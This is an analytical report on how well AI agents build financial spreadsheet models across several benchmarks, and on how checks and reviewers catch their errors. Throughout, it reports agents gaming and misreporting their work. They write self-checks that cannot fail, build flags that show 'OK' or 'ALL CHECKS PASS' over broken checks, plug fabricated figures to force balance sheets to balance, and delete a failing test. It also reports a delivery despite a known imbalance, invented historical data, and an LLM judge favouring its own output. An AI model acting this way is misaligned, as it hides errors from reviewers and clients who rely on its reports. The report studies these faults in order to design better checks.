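| Main cause | 12 Claude and GPT agents | 8 Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen agents |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading or poor judgment | 85% | 52% |
| Errors in building or delivering the model | 13% | 47% |
| Missing sense checks | about 2% | about 1% |

The stronger agents had fewer wrong attempts overall. They made far fewer errors in building and delivering financial models, but they misread instructions at least as often and showed no better professional judgment. If this pattern continues as AI models improve, a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones that a tidy layout doesn't prevent.

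### How much could rules and checks have exposed?

Delivery and technical failures are the easiest to catch. An error-value check finds #NAME? errors, and a one-line test can count blank answer cells. A firm could reasonably hope to catch nearly all of this 15%.

Checks are also well suited to catching implementation errors. A timing flag for the loan would total 45, which a check could compare with the 46 payments in the agreement. One agent recorded a payroll-tax payment as money coming in. If a model with a balance sheet recorded a payment of 5 this way, payables would fall by 5 while cash rose by 5, and the balance check would show a difference of 10. Many tasks don't call for a balance sheet, and in those the best protection is the sign convention, which makes a positive tax payment look odd to a reader.

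A range check would catch the customer share above 100%, which made the estimated market about 50 times too large.

| Main cause | Layout rules that could help a reader | Checks that could fire automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | Units, short steps, linked labels | Comparison with an outside figure, if the error is large |
| Poor professional judgment | Labels that state what a figure includes | Comparison with an outside figure, occasionally |
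| Delivery and technical failures | Hardly needed | Error-value check, count of blank answers |
| Implementation errors | Timing flags, signs, roll-forwards | Balance check, roll-forward check, count of payments |
| Missing sense checks | Units | Range check |

If automatic checks caught everything in the last three rows, they would expose 28% of the wrong attempts (15% + 11% + 2%). For the stronger agents, the figure is about 15%. Both estimates are generous because they assume that every check exists and works.

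A good sense check would also catch some misreadings. Paying a monthly salary twice a month doubles the year's payroll, which a comparison with last year's accounts would reveal. The Canadian interest error is far too small to be caught this way. If outside comparisons caught one in five of the misreadings and errors of judgment, which is only a guess, the total would rise to 28% + 0.2 × 72%, or about 42%. For the stronger agents, it would be about 32%.

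That leaves a person who has read the instructions and knows the trade to catch most of the stronger agents' wrong attempts. Layout can still help. If a row is labelled "Salary, $ per month" and each column covers half a month, a person who checks the row can spot the doubled payroll fairly easily.

The 28% is an estimate of what better checks could still add. These percentages don't measure what checks already contribute. Nearly every agent built a sheet of checks, and the count leaves out any mistake that a check exposed and the agent then corrected. The 28% also covers only the main cause of each failure, so fixing that cause wouldn't always make every answer right.

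### One task in detail

The ten-year daily forecast, which Poeltl and colleagues call DayMonthYear, is useful for comparing the mistakes that checks can catch with the mistakes that agents made. The task requires daily statements, monthly and yearly totals, and a valuation. They estimate that an experienced modeller would need about nine hours to build it.

The valuation's discount rate is the weighted average cost of capital (WACC), the return that lenders and shareholders together require. It depends on how much of the company's value belongs to each group. Suppose lenders have provided $40 million at 5%, shareholders want 10%, and the modeller guesses that the equity is worth $60 million. Ignoring tax, WACC is then 40% × 5% + 60% × 10% = 8%. If the valuation at 8% gives equity of $80 million, the weights were wrong, and the new weights give a WACC of 8.33%. The modeller has to repeat the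 calculation until the assumed and calculated equity values agree.

Poeltl and colleagues give an example mistake for each of the task's five main difficulties. Four of them would trip a fairly simple check:

| Example mistake | Result | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a $100 expense out of cash | Cash too high on every later day | Balance check, if the expense reduced profit |
| Dividing a yearly cost of $36,500 evenly by 12 | $3,041.67 in January instead of $3,100 | Comparing each month with the sum of its days |
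| Charging a daily average of $100 on weekdays only | $500 a week instead of $700 | Comparing a week's cost with seven times the average |
| Not moving the value forward by 201 days | A plausible value for the wrong date | A reader who knows which date Excel's function uses |
| Not recalculating WACC | Equity of $60 million in WACC and $80 million in the result | Comparing the two equity figures |

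The second check has to run monthly. Twelve equal payments still add up to $36,500, so a check on the yearly total would pass.

Most agents made a mistake that this table doesn't show. When asked for the cash-flow movement in share capital (the money shareholders have paid in), seven agents gave the balance, 933.6 million, instead of the movement, 26.4 million. This is like answering 60 when asked how much the example company's receivables rose. The 60 is a correct figure on a balance sheet that balances, but receivables rose by 10.

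No integrity check on the model would flag an error, because the model itself could be right. A label linked to the source row might help, since it would show the name of a balance next to a question about a movement. Comparing several agents' answers could mislead. Seven of them agreed, and a firm that accepted the most common answer might well have chosen 933.6 million.

Other failures on this task were more structural. In ChatGPT for Excel, GPT-5.6 Sol built the daily balance sheet incorrectly, so its cash was off by about 47 million, and it also got the repeated WACC calculation wrong. Kimi K3, in the researchers' own harness, built a monthly approximation with 120 periods instead of the daily model. Such a model can be internally consistent and pass every identity check, but it would fail a check that there are 3,653 periods.

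Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork was the only agent to get all 130 answers right, but its model's timeline was so rigid that the answers were reliable only for the case it had been given. A user who wanted to delay the start by a year would have been safer with a flexible model, once someone had corrected that model's numbers.

### Does better compliance make the answers better?

The commercial products offer a rough test, because the same AI model was about equally accurate in each but followed the modelling standards more closely in some than in others. If documentation, colours and named inputs had a large effect on accuracy, the products that neglected them should have given more wrong answers.

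This is fairly good evidence that finishing touches don't make the numbers right. It is much weaker evidence about the rules that directly affect calculation, because agents used live formulas, correct dollar signs and roll-forwards in nearly all of the products, which left little variation to learn from. Accuracy may have stayed stable partly because nearly all of the products followed these rules.

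The products also differ in their tools and hidden instructions, and one difference could cancel out the effect of another. Researchers would help to settle this if they ran the same agents with and without the house standards and compared the answers as well as the formatting.

Effort may matter more than layout. The agents whose working time rose least as tasks got harder were also among the least accurate. Poeltl and colleagues suggest that capable agents recognise a difficult task and spend longer on it, but this evidence too is only a correlation.

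### Right formulas with wrong numbers

Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* measures formulas and results separately. Finance experts wrote a correct model for each task, and the published results come from 51 tasks that Vals AI keeps private. When an agent builds a model from scratch, an LLM judge checks whether the values are right, whether the formulas use the right cells, and whether the presentation follows banking conventions.

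These were the results for some of the leading AI models on 20 October 2026:

| AI model | Overall score | Numbers | Formulas | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76.7% | 64% | 89% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.9% | 64% | 89% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.7% | 65% | 90% | 82% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max 0902 | 72.0% | 61% | 88% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.7% | 60% | 89% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 61% | 87% | 74% |

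The overall score also includes a variant of each task in which the agent fills in a template. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the benchmark with one that uses a newer judge.

All six models pass formula tests far more often than number tests. Vals AI says this is because a formula passes if it refers to the right inputs, but its result is wrong if any of those inputs is wrong. With the example company's operating costs mistyped as 330 instead of 380, the tax formula still correctly multiplies profit before tax by the tax rate, but it gives 24 instead of 14. Operating profit, profit before tax, profit and closing cash are also wrong, so this one mistake causes five failed number tests and no failed formula tests.

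A few early errors can therefore produce the gap of about 25 points, especially in a long chain of calculations, so the gap doesn't mean that a quarter of the formulas contain a new mistake. Fable 5.1 scored 87% on summaries of supplied company data, where an error affects few other figures, but 70% on discounted cash flow valuations and models of debt-financed buyouts.

Presentation is a poor guide to the numbers. GPT-6 Astra beat Qwen 3.8 Max by 14 points on presentation and trailed it by one point on numbers. (The breakdown needs some care, because it seems to leave out certain failed attempts. Claude Haiku 5.5 has 69% for numbers and more for the other two tests, yet its total for building from scratch is 53.5%.)

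The template version comes closer to testing whether a ready-made structure helps. Experts' models supply the layout, the agent fills in the formulas and values, and the score is the share of graded cells with the right value. Fable 5.1 got 80.8% of those cells right, compared with 64% on number tests from scratch. Grok 4.5 did worse with the template, at 38.3% compared with 60% from scratch. The two versions test different cells, and the template fixes where each value goes, so neither comparison shows conclusively whether the structure helps.

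### Building a model and making its assumptions

MBABench-2.0 supplies the assumptions, so each question has one right answer. In practice, the modeller often has to choose them. GAUGE, a July 2026 benchmark by Lu and colleagues, tests both working from supplied assumptions and choosing them.

The 196 tasks come from professional valuation workbooks. The agent gets basic market data and three years of a company's past accounts, but no analysts' forecasts. It must deliver a workbook with a five-year forecast and a share value, a short investment memo, and a list of sourced assumptions.

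Lu and colleagues grade this work on up to 56 criteria. They use code to test 29, an LLM judge for 23, and numerical rules for the other four. A fail earns 0 points, a pass 60 and an excellent result 100. Gates then cap the score of workbooks with basic faults. Before grading, they classified each criterion as mechanical construction or financial judgment.

They ran 24 agents once on each of 48 tasks. They also recruited 55 people, who did three tasks each under the same rules but without the agents' time limit:

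| Builder | Mechanical criteria passed | Judgment criteria passed | Gap in points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 senior analysts | 92.5% | 88.9% | 3.6 | 88.3 |
| 18 junior analysts | 85.8% | 59.1% | 26.7 | 66.0 |
| 25 finance students | 65.7% | 45.2% | 20.5 | 43.2 |
| Claude Fable 5, the best agent | 93% | 78% | 15 | 53.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, the lowest-scoring agent | 61% | 21% | 40 | 9.3 |

All 24 agents did better on mechanical criteria than on judgment criteria. Mechanical pass rates ranged from 61% to 93% and judgment pass rates from 21% to 78%. The median gap was 26 points, almost exactly the same as the junior analysts' gap. The senior analysts had only a small gap, so the difference can't be explained simply by the judgment criteria being harder for everyone.

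Agents with higher mechanical pass rates also tend to have higher judgment pass rates. The correlation is about 0.9, presumably because a more capable AI model is better at both. But the best and worst agents account for much of this correlation. Among the sixteen agents with mechanical pass rates between 79% and 86%, judgment pass rates ranged from 47% to 73%. Mechanical quality can help a firm rule out a poor agent, but it isn't enough to choose among the decent ones.

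The overall scores are harder to interpret. Fable 5 passed more criteria of both kinds than the junior analysts and triggered fewer gates, yet it scored about 13 points lower. Either the juniors earned many more excellent grades on the criteria they passed, or the two sets of figures are not fully comparable. A model that passed every criterion but earned no excellent grades would score 60, so Fable's 53.4 represents mostly adequate work rather than a workbook that is half wrong.

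The agents also had only 30 minutes per task, while the median human attempt took between 200 and 273 minutes. The researchers switched off extended reasoning for most of the agents. More time might well have helped, but the junior analysts took about four hours and still had a gap of 27 points.

The judgment failures often involved fitting a standard calculation to a particular company. Agents defined free cash flow (the cash left for lenders and shareholders after capital spending) correctly in 98% of cases, but separated spending that maintains the business from spending that expands it in only 2%. The example company spends 60 a year on fixed assets, of which perhaps 40 replaces worn-out machines and 20 pays for growth. If the company stops growing, it no longer needs to spend the 20, but a model with a single row for capital spending can't show this, even if the row is consistent, labelled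 and correctly linked to the cash flow statement.

Agents also seem to pick round numbers. Of the 532 completed models that stated a WACC, 40% used a multiple of half a percentage point, such as 8.5%, compared with 12% of 120 professional workbooks. The agents' rankings of companies by risk agreed with an analyst's about as closely as analysts' rankings agreed with one another, but the agents were less precise about how much risk should change the WACC.

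### When there is no single right number

For many assumptions, "right" can only mean defensible. When Lu and colleagues compared professionals' models of the same company, how often two figures fell within a set tolerance of each other depended heavily on the quantity:

| Quantity | Pairs that agreed |
|---|---|
| Risk-free interest rate | 66% |
| Next year's revenue | 47% |
| Tax rate | 32% |
| Long-term growth | 27% |
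| Share price | 24% |
| WACC | 13% |

Agreement is highest for the risk-free rate, which analysts can mostly look up, and lowest for WACC, which combines several judgments. The typical difference in WACC was 1.47 percentage points. For a company expected to produce 10 a year forever, the value is 10 ÷ 0.08 = 125 at a WACC of 8%, and 10 ÷ 0.0947 ≈ 106 at 9.47%. A model using either WACC could follow every rule in the FAST Standard and pass every check.

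GAUGE therefore accepts a range. For WACC, the range extends 3.74 percentage points either side of the figure in the professional's own workbook, but excludes anything outside the middle 80% of values for that industry. If the professional used 8% and the industry range is 6.5% to 10.5%, any rate from 6.5% to 10.5% earns full marks. The same company would be worth 154 at 6.5% and 95 at 10.5%.

To test the industry ranges, Lu and colleagues shifted professionals' assumptions by twice the typical disagreement between analysts. The ranges rejected 66% of the shifted values and accepted 81% of the originals. Passing this check means that an assumption isn't unusual, and an automatic sense check can't establish much more than that.

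Such ranges could also go into an agent's instructions. When Lu and colleagues gave agents tables of typical assumptions by industry, the agents' scores for valuation judgment rose by 4 points and their mechanical scores didn't change. Training an AI model on 146 selected attempts raised its valuation score by 8.4 points, but its score for assumptions fell by 4.9 and its overall score hardly moved. The gains were mostly on criteria that compare a figure with professional ranges, so the agents may only have learned which values are usual. Still, a firm that wants better numbers would probably gain more from adding normal ranges to its house standard than from adding more rules on fonts and print areas.

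## Can the checks an agent writes for itself be trusted?

In MBABench-2.0, nearly every agent delivered a sheet of checks and a master flag, yet even the most accurate agent got more than half of the hard tasks wrong. Many of the wrong workbooks presumably had a flag that read "OK", partly because no set of checks covers every error. Agents also write checks that can't fail, flags that ignore broken checks, and balance sheets that balance only because they contain invented figures.

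### Checks that cannot fail

In one task that Poeltl and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra in Codex forecast each figure as the average of its values over the past five years. It then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those values. An average always lies within that range, so the check would pass whatever the data.

Suppose a company's revenue was 400, 420, 450, 480 and 500. The forecast is 450, which passes the check even though it is 10% below the latest year and the company has grown every year. If someone mistypes the 500 as 5,000, the forecast jumps to 1,350. The check still passes, because 1,350 is below the highest past figure, which is now 5,000.

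The house standards required every agent to compare key outputs "against benchmarks or comparables" on the checks sheet, but most agents compared them only with other figures in the same workbook. In a revenue task, Astra's "same-sample benchmark" was a second forecast built from the same inputs. In a task on financial ratios, it ran internal break-even tests beside a note saying there were no external benchmarks. GPT-6 in ChatGPT Pro also judged its forecast errors only against another forecast in the same workbook.

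These comparisons can confirm that the arithmetic is consistent. They say nothing about whether a valuation or a cash balance is plausible.

Lack of access explains some of this. The coding tools ran behind a firewall that let them contact only the AI vendor, so an agent in Codex couldn't look up an industry's profit margins. But Fable 5.1 in Claude Code worked behind the same kind of firewall and often did better. In a cash flow task, it compared debt service, distributions, interest, cash and repayments with stated ranges that it had set by judgment. It often gave such ranges an owner and a date. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 also tested their results this way in Claude Cowork, where Opus 5 checked a loan's instalment, effective annual rate and interest burden against outside ranges. Such checks were rare in the Excel add-ins, including with Opus 5.

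Even the better checks have limits. Fable sometimes derived its ranges from the workbook's own inputs. A range drawn from an AI model's general knowledge is also hard for a reviewer to verify and may rest on the same misunderstanding as the calculation. Most of the stronger agents' wrong attempts came from misread instructions and poor judgment, which are the errors a check by the same agent is least likely to help with.

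The benchmark gives little weight to this fault. Comparing outputs with something outside the workbook is worth less than one point in 100, and an agent can miss that criterion and still pass the task. Astra in Codex tops the leaderboard with sense checks that compare outputs only with other parts of the workbook.

### Flags that ignore broken checks

A check can be well designed and still fail to reach the person who needs it. In a workbook that Grok 4.6 built, the master flag summarised 24 checks with this formula:

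=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")

COUNTIF counts the cells that match a given value, here the word FAIL. If there are none, the flag shows "OK". But a check whose own formula has broken shows an error code such as #VALUE! instead of FAIL, so COUNTIF doesn't count it and the flag can still show "OK". A flag built with MAX would itself show #VALUE!.

Counting the passes avoids the problem. If each working check shows PASS, the formula becomes:

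=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"PASS")=24,"OK","FAIL")

| State of the 24 checks | Flag that counts failures | Flag that counts passes |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | OK | OK |
| One fails | FAIL | FAIL |
| One shows #VALUE! | OK | FAIL |
| One is blank | OK | FAIL |
| All 24 show #VALUE! | OK | FAIL |

Modelling standards normally discourage typing a number like the 24 into a formula, but a fixed number is safer here if it is stored where the agent can't edit it. ROWS(D7:D30) would count the rows automatically, so nobody would have to update the formula after adding a check. But if an agent deleted a row containing a failing check, the row count would fall too, and the flag would return to "OK". At least one agent in GAUGE deleted a test that had failed.

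Poeltl and colleagues found dozens of workbooks, built by several agents, in which a flag showed "OK" even though checks it covered were broken. That is a small share of the roughly 2,000 attempts. The faulty formula behind these flags may well be more common, since it does no harm until a check breaks.

Agents do write checks that break. Opus 5 in Claude Cowork often wrote check formulas that did arithmetic on whole ranges without marking the formulas as array formulas, which Excel sometimes needs to process a range cell by cell. In one workbook, 18 of its check formulas returned #VALUE!, and a flag that counted failures would not have counted any of them.

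The house standards require a single flag on the cover that turns red if any check fails, but some agents built flags that couldn't do this. In Claude for Excel, Opus 5 often made the flag plain text or gave it a fixed green colour. One of its summaries read "ALL CHECKS PASS" while the debt calculation contained #NAME? errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a flag a fixed blue background. GPT-6 Astra met this requirement with a flag linked to the checks and set to turn red.

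### Balance sheets that balance on invented figures

In FrontierFinance, Krumdick and colleagues found that balance sheets by GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 often balanced only because the agents had plugged in implausible, fabricated values. In several cases, the agents had also bypassed their own checks or built them in a way that made them useless.

The invented values sat among correct ones, so graders could find them only by detailed inspection. A passing balance check may even do harm, because it can lead reviewers to think they don't need to read the balance sheet closely.

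Lu and colleagues told their agents that the balance sheet had to balance with "no plug to 'other'". An LLM judge then grades the way it balances on three levels:

- **Fail:** a meaningless "other" line absorbs the error.
- **Pass:** there is no artificial plug, and any remaining difference goes to cash or a credit line for a legitimate reason.
- **Excellent:** the balancing item makes economic sense, and the workbook documents how it works.

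This is a reasonable way to separate a plug from ordinary borrowing, but it can be hard to apply. Step 3.7 Flash, for example, typed the same invented assets into every year of a balance sheet, but the published description of the case doesn't show that they were there to close a gap. A roll-forward check wouldn't flag them, because a balance that never changes needs no movement in the cash flow statement. Someone would have to compare them with the company's published accounts.

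The finished workbook often doesn't show whether an agent was cheating or filling in missing data badly, since either could produce the same file. Krumdick and colleagues do say that the fabricated values served merely to satisfy the balance requirement.

The checks sheet in the unbalanced telecoms workbook contained five FAILs. Lu and colleagues write in one part of their paper that the agent knew about the imbalance, but in another that it never ran the checks, in which case it wouldn't have seen the FAILs. Either way, a firm deciding whether to accept a workbook needs a test that doesn't depend on the agent's good faith or attention.

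### Is a false all-clear worse than no check?

Poeltl and colleagues argue that a false "all clear" is worse for a client than no feedback at all. Whether it is depends on how people react to an "all clear".

Suppose that a reviewer working without any checks would find 63% of the errors in a workbook, as people working alone did in one of Panko's experiments. The agent's checks expose 20% of the errors automatically, and the reviewer, reassured by the flag, finds a share s of the rest. The checks help only if:

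0.20 + 0.80 × s > 0.63

This requires s to be above about 54%. The checks could therefore make the reviewer somewhat less careful and still do more good than harm. But if the checks can't fail, they expose nothing, the 0.20 becomes zero, and any loss of care makes the result worse. (The 20% is invented, and none of the three benchmarks measured how reviewers respond to a flag.)

An agent can use the checks to correct its own work before anyone else sees it, which the argument also leaves out. The GAUGE agents that usually recalculated produced unbalanced balance sheets less often than the others, which is weak evidence that self-correction helps.

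Lu and colleagues describe two cases that show how much depends on what an agent does after an error. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek v4-pro hit the same Python error near the end of a task, when their scripts ran into merged cells. Grok, which was building a model of Wells Fargo, listed the merged cells, moved the text in the way and reran all its checks. Its workbook triggered no gates.

DeepSeek wrote a working balance check into a model of the insurer Chubb, but delivered the workbook without fixing the imbalance the check exposed. Before delivery, it searched for leftover typed numbers, narrowed the search to skip merged cells, and accepted the ones it found as legitimate inputs. After GAUGE's software recalculated the workbook, the balance check showed a gap of $11 billion in the first forecast year and $285 billion in the last.

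Agents can also misread the results of their own tests. On a model of the retailer TJX, Step 3.7 Flash ran a script that printed "All final checks passed!", but the recalculated workbook had 14 error cells and failed 13 of the 22 main tests in GAUGE's own code. Hunyuan hy3 began its verification commands with an instruction to close LibreOffice that also shut down the commands themselves, so three attempts in a row produced no output or error message. On its last turn, the agent left out the instruction and saw that #VALUE! errors remained, but it had no turns left to fix them.

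A script that reports "24 checks run, 24 passed" would have prevented the last of these confusions, because no output can mean either that every check passed or that none ran. A flag should count passes for the same reason.

Poeltl and colleagues are probably right about the person who receives the workbook, but the reply is right about the agent. In the telecoms workbook, deleting the agent's checks would have lost a good warning. A firm can act on both points by telling the agent to build and use checks, but keeping the agent's "OK" off the cover until a separate program has recalculated the workbook and tested the flag.

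### Who should write the checks?

The simplest remedy is for someone else to write the checks that decide whether a firm accepts the workbook. The best person is often whoever wrote the request, because that person knows what the agent was supposed to build. Before the agent starts, they can write down a few facts that the finished model must match:

- The loan has 46 quarterly payments.
- The forecast covers 3,653 days.
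- Last year's operating costs were 372.

Agents in MBABench-2.0 got the first two wrong, and a check written from the request would have caught both mistakes.

A second AI model is cheaper than a person, but it may not be independent enough. In FrontierFinance, Krumdick and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6 as a judge and found evidence that it significantly favoured its own work. It also scored AI-built financial models too highly in general. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% across all 25 tasks, while human experts gave it 70.9% on the ten they graded. Detailed written criteria raised the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.62.

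Two later benchmarks showed no such favouritism. When Poeltl and colleagues replaced their GPT-5.6 Sol judge with Fable 5.1, the gap between an agent running on Fable and a higher-scoring one running on GPT-6 Astra went from 11.3 points to 11.6. When Lu and colleagues had a GPT model regrade work that a Claude model had judged, scores fell by about five points, whether or not Claude had built the workbook. All these judges had detailed criteria, so the results may not apply to an AI model asked simply to look for mistakes.

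Using a different company's AI model as the checker is therefore a sensible precaution, but it doesn't protect against a misunderstanding that many models share, such as the wrong answer on share capital that seven agents gave.

A firm should avoid rewarding an agent merely for including checks, whoever writes them. One of GAUGE's criteria requires only a visible sheet that collects the main checks and shows TRUE or FALSE for each. This is harmless in GAUGE, because separate code tests whether the balance sheet balances. A firm that used this criterion as its only test would accept a sheet on which every check was broken or could never fail.

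### Testing a check before relying on it

Planting an error to see whether the flag turns red works for an agent's checks as well as a person's, and a program can do it automatically on a copy of the workbook. Programmers call this mutation testing. It needs at least two kinds of planted error, because each tests something different:

1. Reverse the receivables movement in the cash flow statement. If the flag stays green, the balance check isn't working, perhaps because a formula is plugging the gap.
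2. Replace one of the checks with =NA(), which produces the error code #N/A. If the flag stays green, it is ignoring broken checks.

Where an error is planted matters as much as what kind it is. In the example of the averaged forecast, typing 900 over the 450 makes the check fail, so the check looks sound, but mistyping a past year's 500 as 5,000 does not. A planted error should therefore go where real mistakes occur, usually in the inputs or early calculations, not in the figure the check reads.

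Poeltl and colleagues tested their own LLM judge with planted errors. For each of its 109 criteria, they prepared one workbook that met the criterion and another in which the task's author had planted a violation. The judge graded each workbook three times. It missed the violation in 11 of the 327 gradings of flawed workbooks (3.4%) and raised one false alarm.

The judge missed 11.1% of the violations in 12 real workbooks that agents had built and human experts had also graded. Real errors were apparently harder to find than planted ones, even though the planted ones were designed to be hard to spot. Real errors are probably harder for a workbook's checks to catch, too. A check that misses a planted error is faulty, but catching one is only modest evidence that the check will catch the next real mistake.

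It also helps to change an input and watch the outputs, as ICAEW recommends for any model. The benchmark requires a model to keep working after large but plausible changes, such as halving revenue, tripling the useful life of an asset or moving the valuation date by a year. In one valuation by Gemini 3.8 Flash, a year with no pre-tax income would produce a #DIV/0! error that spreads to the company's value. Astra's formulas in ChatGPT were usually more robust, because they allowed for cases such as a zero interest rate.

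The judge had to work out from the formulas whether the model would break, without changing any inputs. That is harder and less reliable than changing the inputs and recalculating. A firm can run this test with a short program that changes each input by 10%, recalculates, and lists the outputs that changed. An input that affects nothing is probably disconnected from the model, and an output that never changes is probably a typed-in number rather than a formula.

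This test also exposes many typed plugs, but only if the changed input alters the error that the plug hides. To expose the example company's plug of −20, the program would have to change receivables rather than, say, the tax rate.

Recalculating the workbook in a separate program is the easiest test to automate. GAUGE does this for every file, and the gaps in the Chubb and telecoms models appeared in the agents' own check rows once the software had recalculated the workbooks. Poeltl and colleagues built recalculation into one of their harnesses, which returns fresh results to the AI model after every formula edit. We can't tell from their results how much recalculation helped, because that harness also differed from the commercial products in other ways, including a limit of 40 calls to the AI model.

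The tests complement one another:

| Fault | Plant an error | Change an input | Recalculate the workbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average compared with its own data | Exposed if the error is in the past figures | Exposed if someone sees that the check never reacts | Not exposed |
| Flag that counts only FAILs | Exposed if the error produces an error code in a check | Exposed only if the change breaks a check | Exposes the broken checks, but not the flaw in the flag |
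| Typed plug | Not exposed | Exposed if the change alters the hidden error | Not exposed |
| Plug calculated by a formula | Exposed, because the flag stays green | Not exposed | Not exposed |

None of these tests, when run automatically, would reveal that the example company's tax formula uses operating profit. To catch that error, someone has to recalculate the tax from the original request without looking at the agent's formula. Doing this for a whole model would mean building it twice, but it might take only an hour for four or five of the figures that matter most to the decision, such as the first year's tax, the first interest payment and the final debt balance.

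## Does a standard layout help whoever reviews the agent's work?

A standard layout probably helps the reviewer, but no study appears to have compared standard and loose layouts in agent-built workbooks, either for review time or for the number of errors found. The indirect evidence is stronger for some conventions than for others. Marked inputs, cited sources and one formula per row give a reviewer something to test, while a professional appearance may only make the reviewer less careful.

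### How long a review takes

Krumdick and colleagues report more than 50 hours of grading for ten tasks, or about 2.5 hours for each AI-built workbook. GPT-5.4 took about an hour to build a model, and for two of its ten models the graders thought it would be quicker to start again. If starting again takes a person the average 18.3 hours, the expected time per model is:

1 + 2.5 + 0.2 × 18.3 ≈ 7.2 hours

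For Opus 4.6, where the graders would have restarted six of the ten, the same calculation gives about 14 hours. Both figures are below 18.3 hours, but they leave out the time needed to correct the models worth keeping, which nobody measured. Since the agent's work takes only about an hour of the total, a layout that made review and repair quicker would save more time than a faster agent.

The closest measurements come from people reading spreadsheets that other people had built. Rajalingham and colleagues found that readers caught far more planted errors in a structured layout than in an ordinary one. Galletta and colleagues tried five ways of presenting a single page to MBA students. Those who read it on paper found more errors than those who read it on screen, but took longer. Printing each formula in small type under its result did not improve performance.

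Audits of working spreadsheets give a good reason to mark inputs. Powell and colleagues planned to look for errors early in each audit by changing inputs and watching the results. In many workbooks this was ineffective or impossible, because the auditors couldn't tell the inputs and outputs from the other numbers. Agents given a house standard usually collect the inputs in one place and mark them in blue, so a reviewer can run this test straight away.

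The audits took 3.25 hours on average. The number of sheets was more closely related to audit time than any other measure of size or complexity that Powell and colleagues recorded. They also rated each workbook's design but did not report whether better-designed workbooks were quicker to audit.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. A program could write the same model, with the same planted errors, in a standard layout and in a loose one, and each reviewer could check one version in a timed session.

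### What experienced reviewers find

Ian Schnoor runs the Financial Modeling Institute, which accredits modellers, and tests Excel agents on a webcast with two other specialists. In ICAEW's *AI in Excel* (January 2026), he describes asking an agent for a formula to tidy up 1,000 rows of data. Within a second it wrote 1,000 different formulas, all containing typed numbers. Another time, an agent produced two enormous lines of formula that took the three specialists a while to understand.

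If one formula had been copied down the column, a reviewer would have had to read only that formula instead of 1,000. Schnoor also found that an agent given the same problem three times produced three different solutions. A reviewer who has learned how one workbook works may therefore have to start again with the next, unless a standard fixes the layout.

By June, ICAEW was reporting Schnoor's view that AI tools had become able to build strong models in February 2026, and it published a checklist of 13 points for reviewing them. Software can do much of the searching, but it leaves most of the decisions to a person:

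| Point on the checklist | What a program can find | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden sheets, rows and columns | All of them | Whether there is a good reason |
| Numbers typed inside formulas | Most of them | Which ones are harmless |
| Formulas that change along a row | Every break in the pattern | Whether the change is deliberate |
| A balance sheet forced to balance | Balances that don't match their movements | Whether the balancing item is real |
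| Over-depreciated assets | Assets below zero | Whether the assumed useful lives are realistic |
| Limits on capacity | Very little | Whether the company could make that much |

The searches in the top three rows work in almost any workbook. But a program has to identify what each row holds before it can find a mismatched balance or a negative asset, and consistent labels and sheet names help a program do this as much as they help a person.

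Powell and colleagues thought that an audit would take less time if the auditor had access to the person who built the spreadsheet. An agent can answer questions at any hour, but the reviewer has to verify its answers as well as the spreadsheet. Schnoor advises asking the AI whether it has hidden anything or linked to other files, and then checking anyway, because the tool has given him wrong answers and corrected them only when he challenged it.

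Some of the checklist may already be out of date. ICAEW says AI is notorious for changing formulas partway across a forecast, but Poeltl and colleagues found in October that agents generally anchored their cell references correctly. Checking for such changes still takes only seconds, so there is little reason to stop.

Feldman, in *Ranking the Best AI Tools for Financial Modeling (2026)*, reports a hands-on test by Wall Street Prep, a firm that sells modelling courses and advises banks on AI tools. Each of four tools built a three-statement model of Apple from the same prompt, and the firm marked the results as it would mark a trainee's work. These are two of the marks out of ten:

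| Tool | Formatting | Historical data, assumptions and sources |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, an Excel add-in | 7 | 5 |
| Claude | 5 | 3 |
| ChatGPT | 2 | 7 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1 | 8 |

Shortcut and Claude produced the two best-looking models, but these had the worst data. Both had invented many of the historical figures, which were only slightly wrong and added up to the correct subtotals. According to Feldman, checking these figures cell by cell would have taken longer than typing in the correct ones from Apple's accounts.

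The same thing can happen in the example company. Its opening balance sheet has receivables of 50 and fixed assets of 200. If an agent enters 60 and 190, total assets are still 350, so the subtotal and balance checks pass. Both figures are blue and in the inputs section, as the standard requires. If each number had a page reference to the accounts beside it, a reviewer who checked the page would find the mistake much more quickly.

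A model can be easy to check without looking professional. Copilot built the simplest model, which made its mistakes easier to spot, and ChatGPT's historical balance sheet was the easiest to audit despite its poor presentation.

This test used one company, one prompt and AI models from early 2026, and Shortcut made almost no data errors on a second attempt. Schnoor and Wall Street Prep both benefit if people conclude that they still need modelling skills, which is a reason to discount their general advice somewhat, but not to doubt that the figures were wrong. Feldman recommends giving the tool the company's accounts instead of letting it search for data, which also gives the reviewer a known document to check the figures against.

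### Workbooks that follow the standard and still defeat a reviewer

The nested debt model that Fable 5.1 built in Claude Cowork gave the right answers across roughly 150,000 cells, but a reviewer would have found that very hard to confirm. Its formulas nest IF, SUMIFS and INDEX inside one another. Each cell shows only the final result, so to test it the reviewer has to work out which condition applied, which rows the formula added up and which value it looked up. Finding the cause of a wrong answer would have been just as slow.

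The number of cells matters less to a reviewer than the number of distinct formulas. In a task that compared leasing with buying, GPT-6 Astra in Codex copied about 122,000 formulas across 1,200 columns, or roughly 100 per column. If each row is consistent, a reviewer has about 100 formulas to read, and software can check the copies. The file is slow to recalculate, but a patient person could review it in a day. Nesting removes this advantage because even one formula may take a long time to understand.

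Copying whole calculations is a different problem. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code built a cash flow schedule of 277 by 86 cells and copied it three times. A reviewer has to confirm that the copies agree, and anyone fixing an error has to fix it in every copy. A single schedule with a cell for choosing the case would avoid both jobs.

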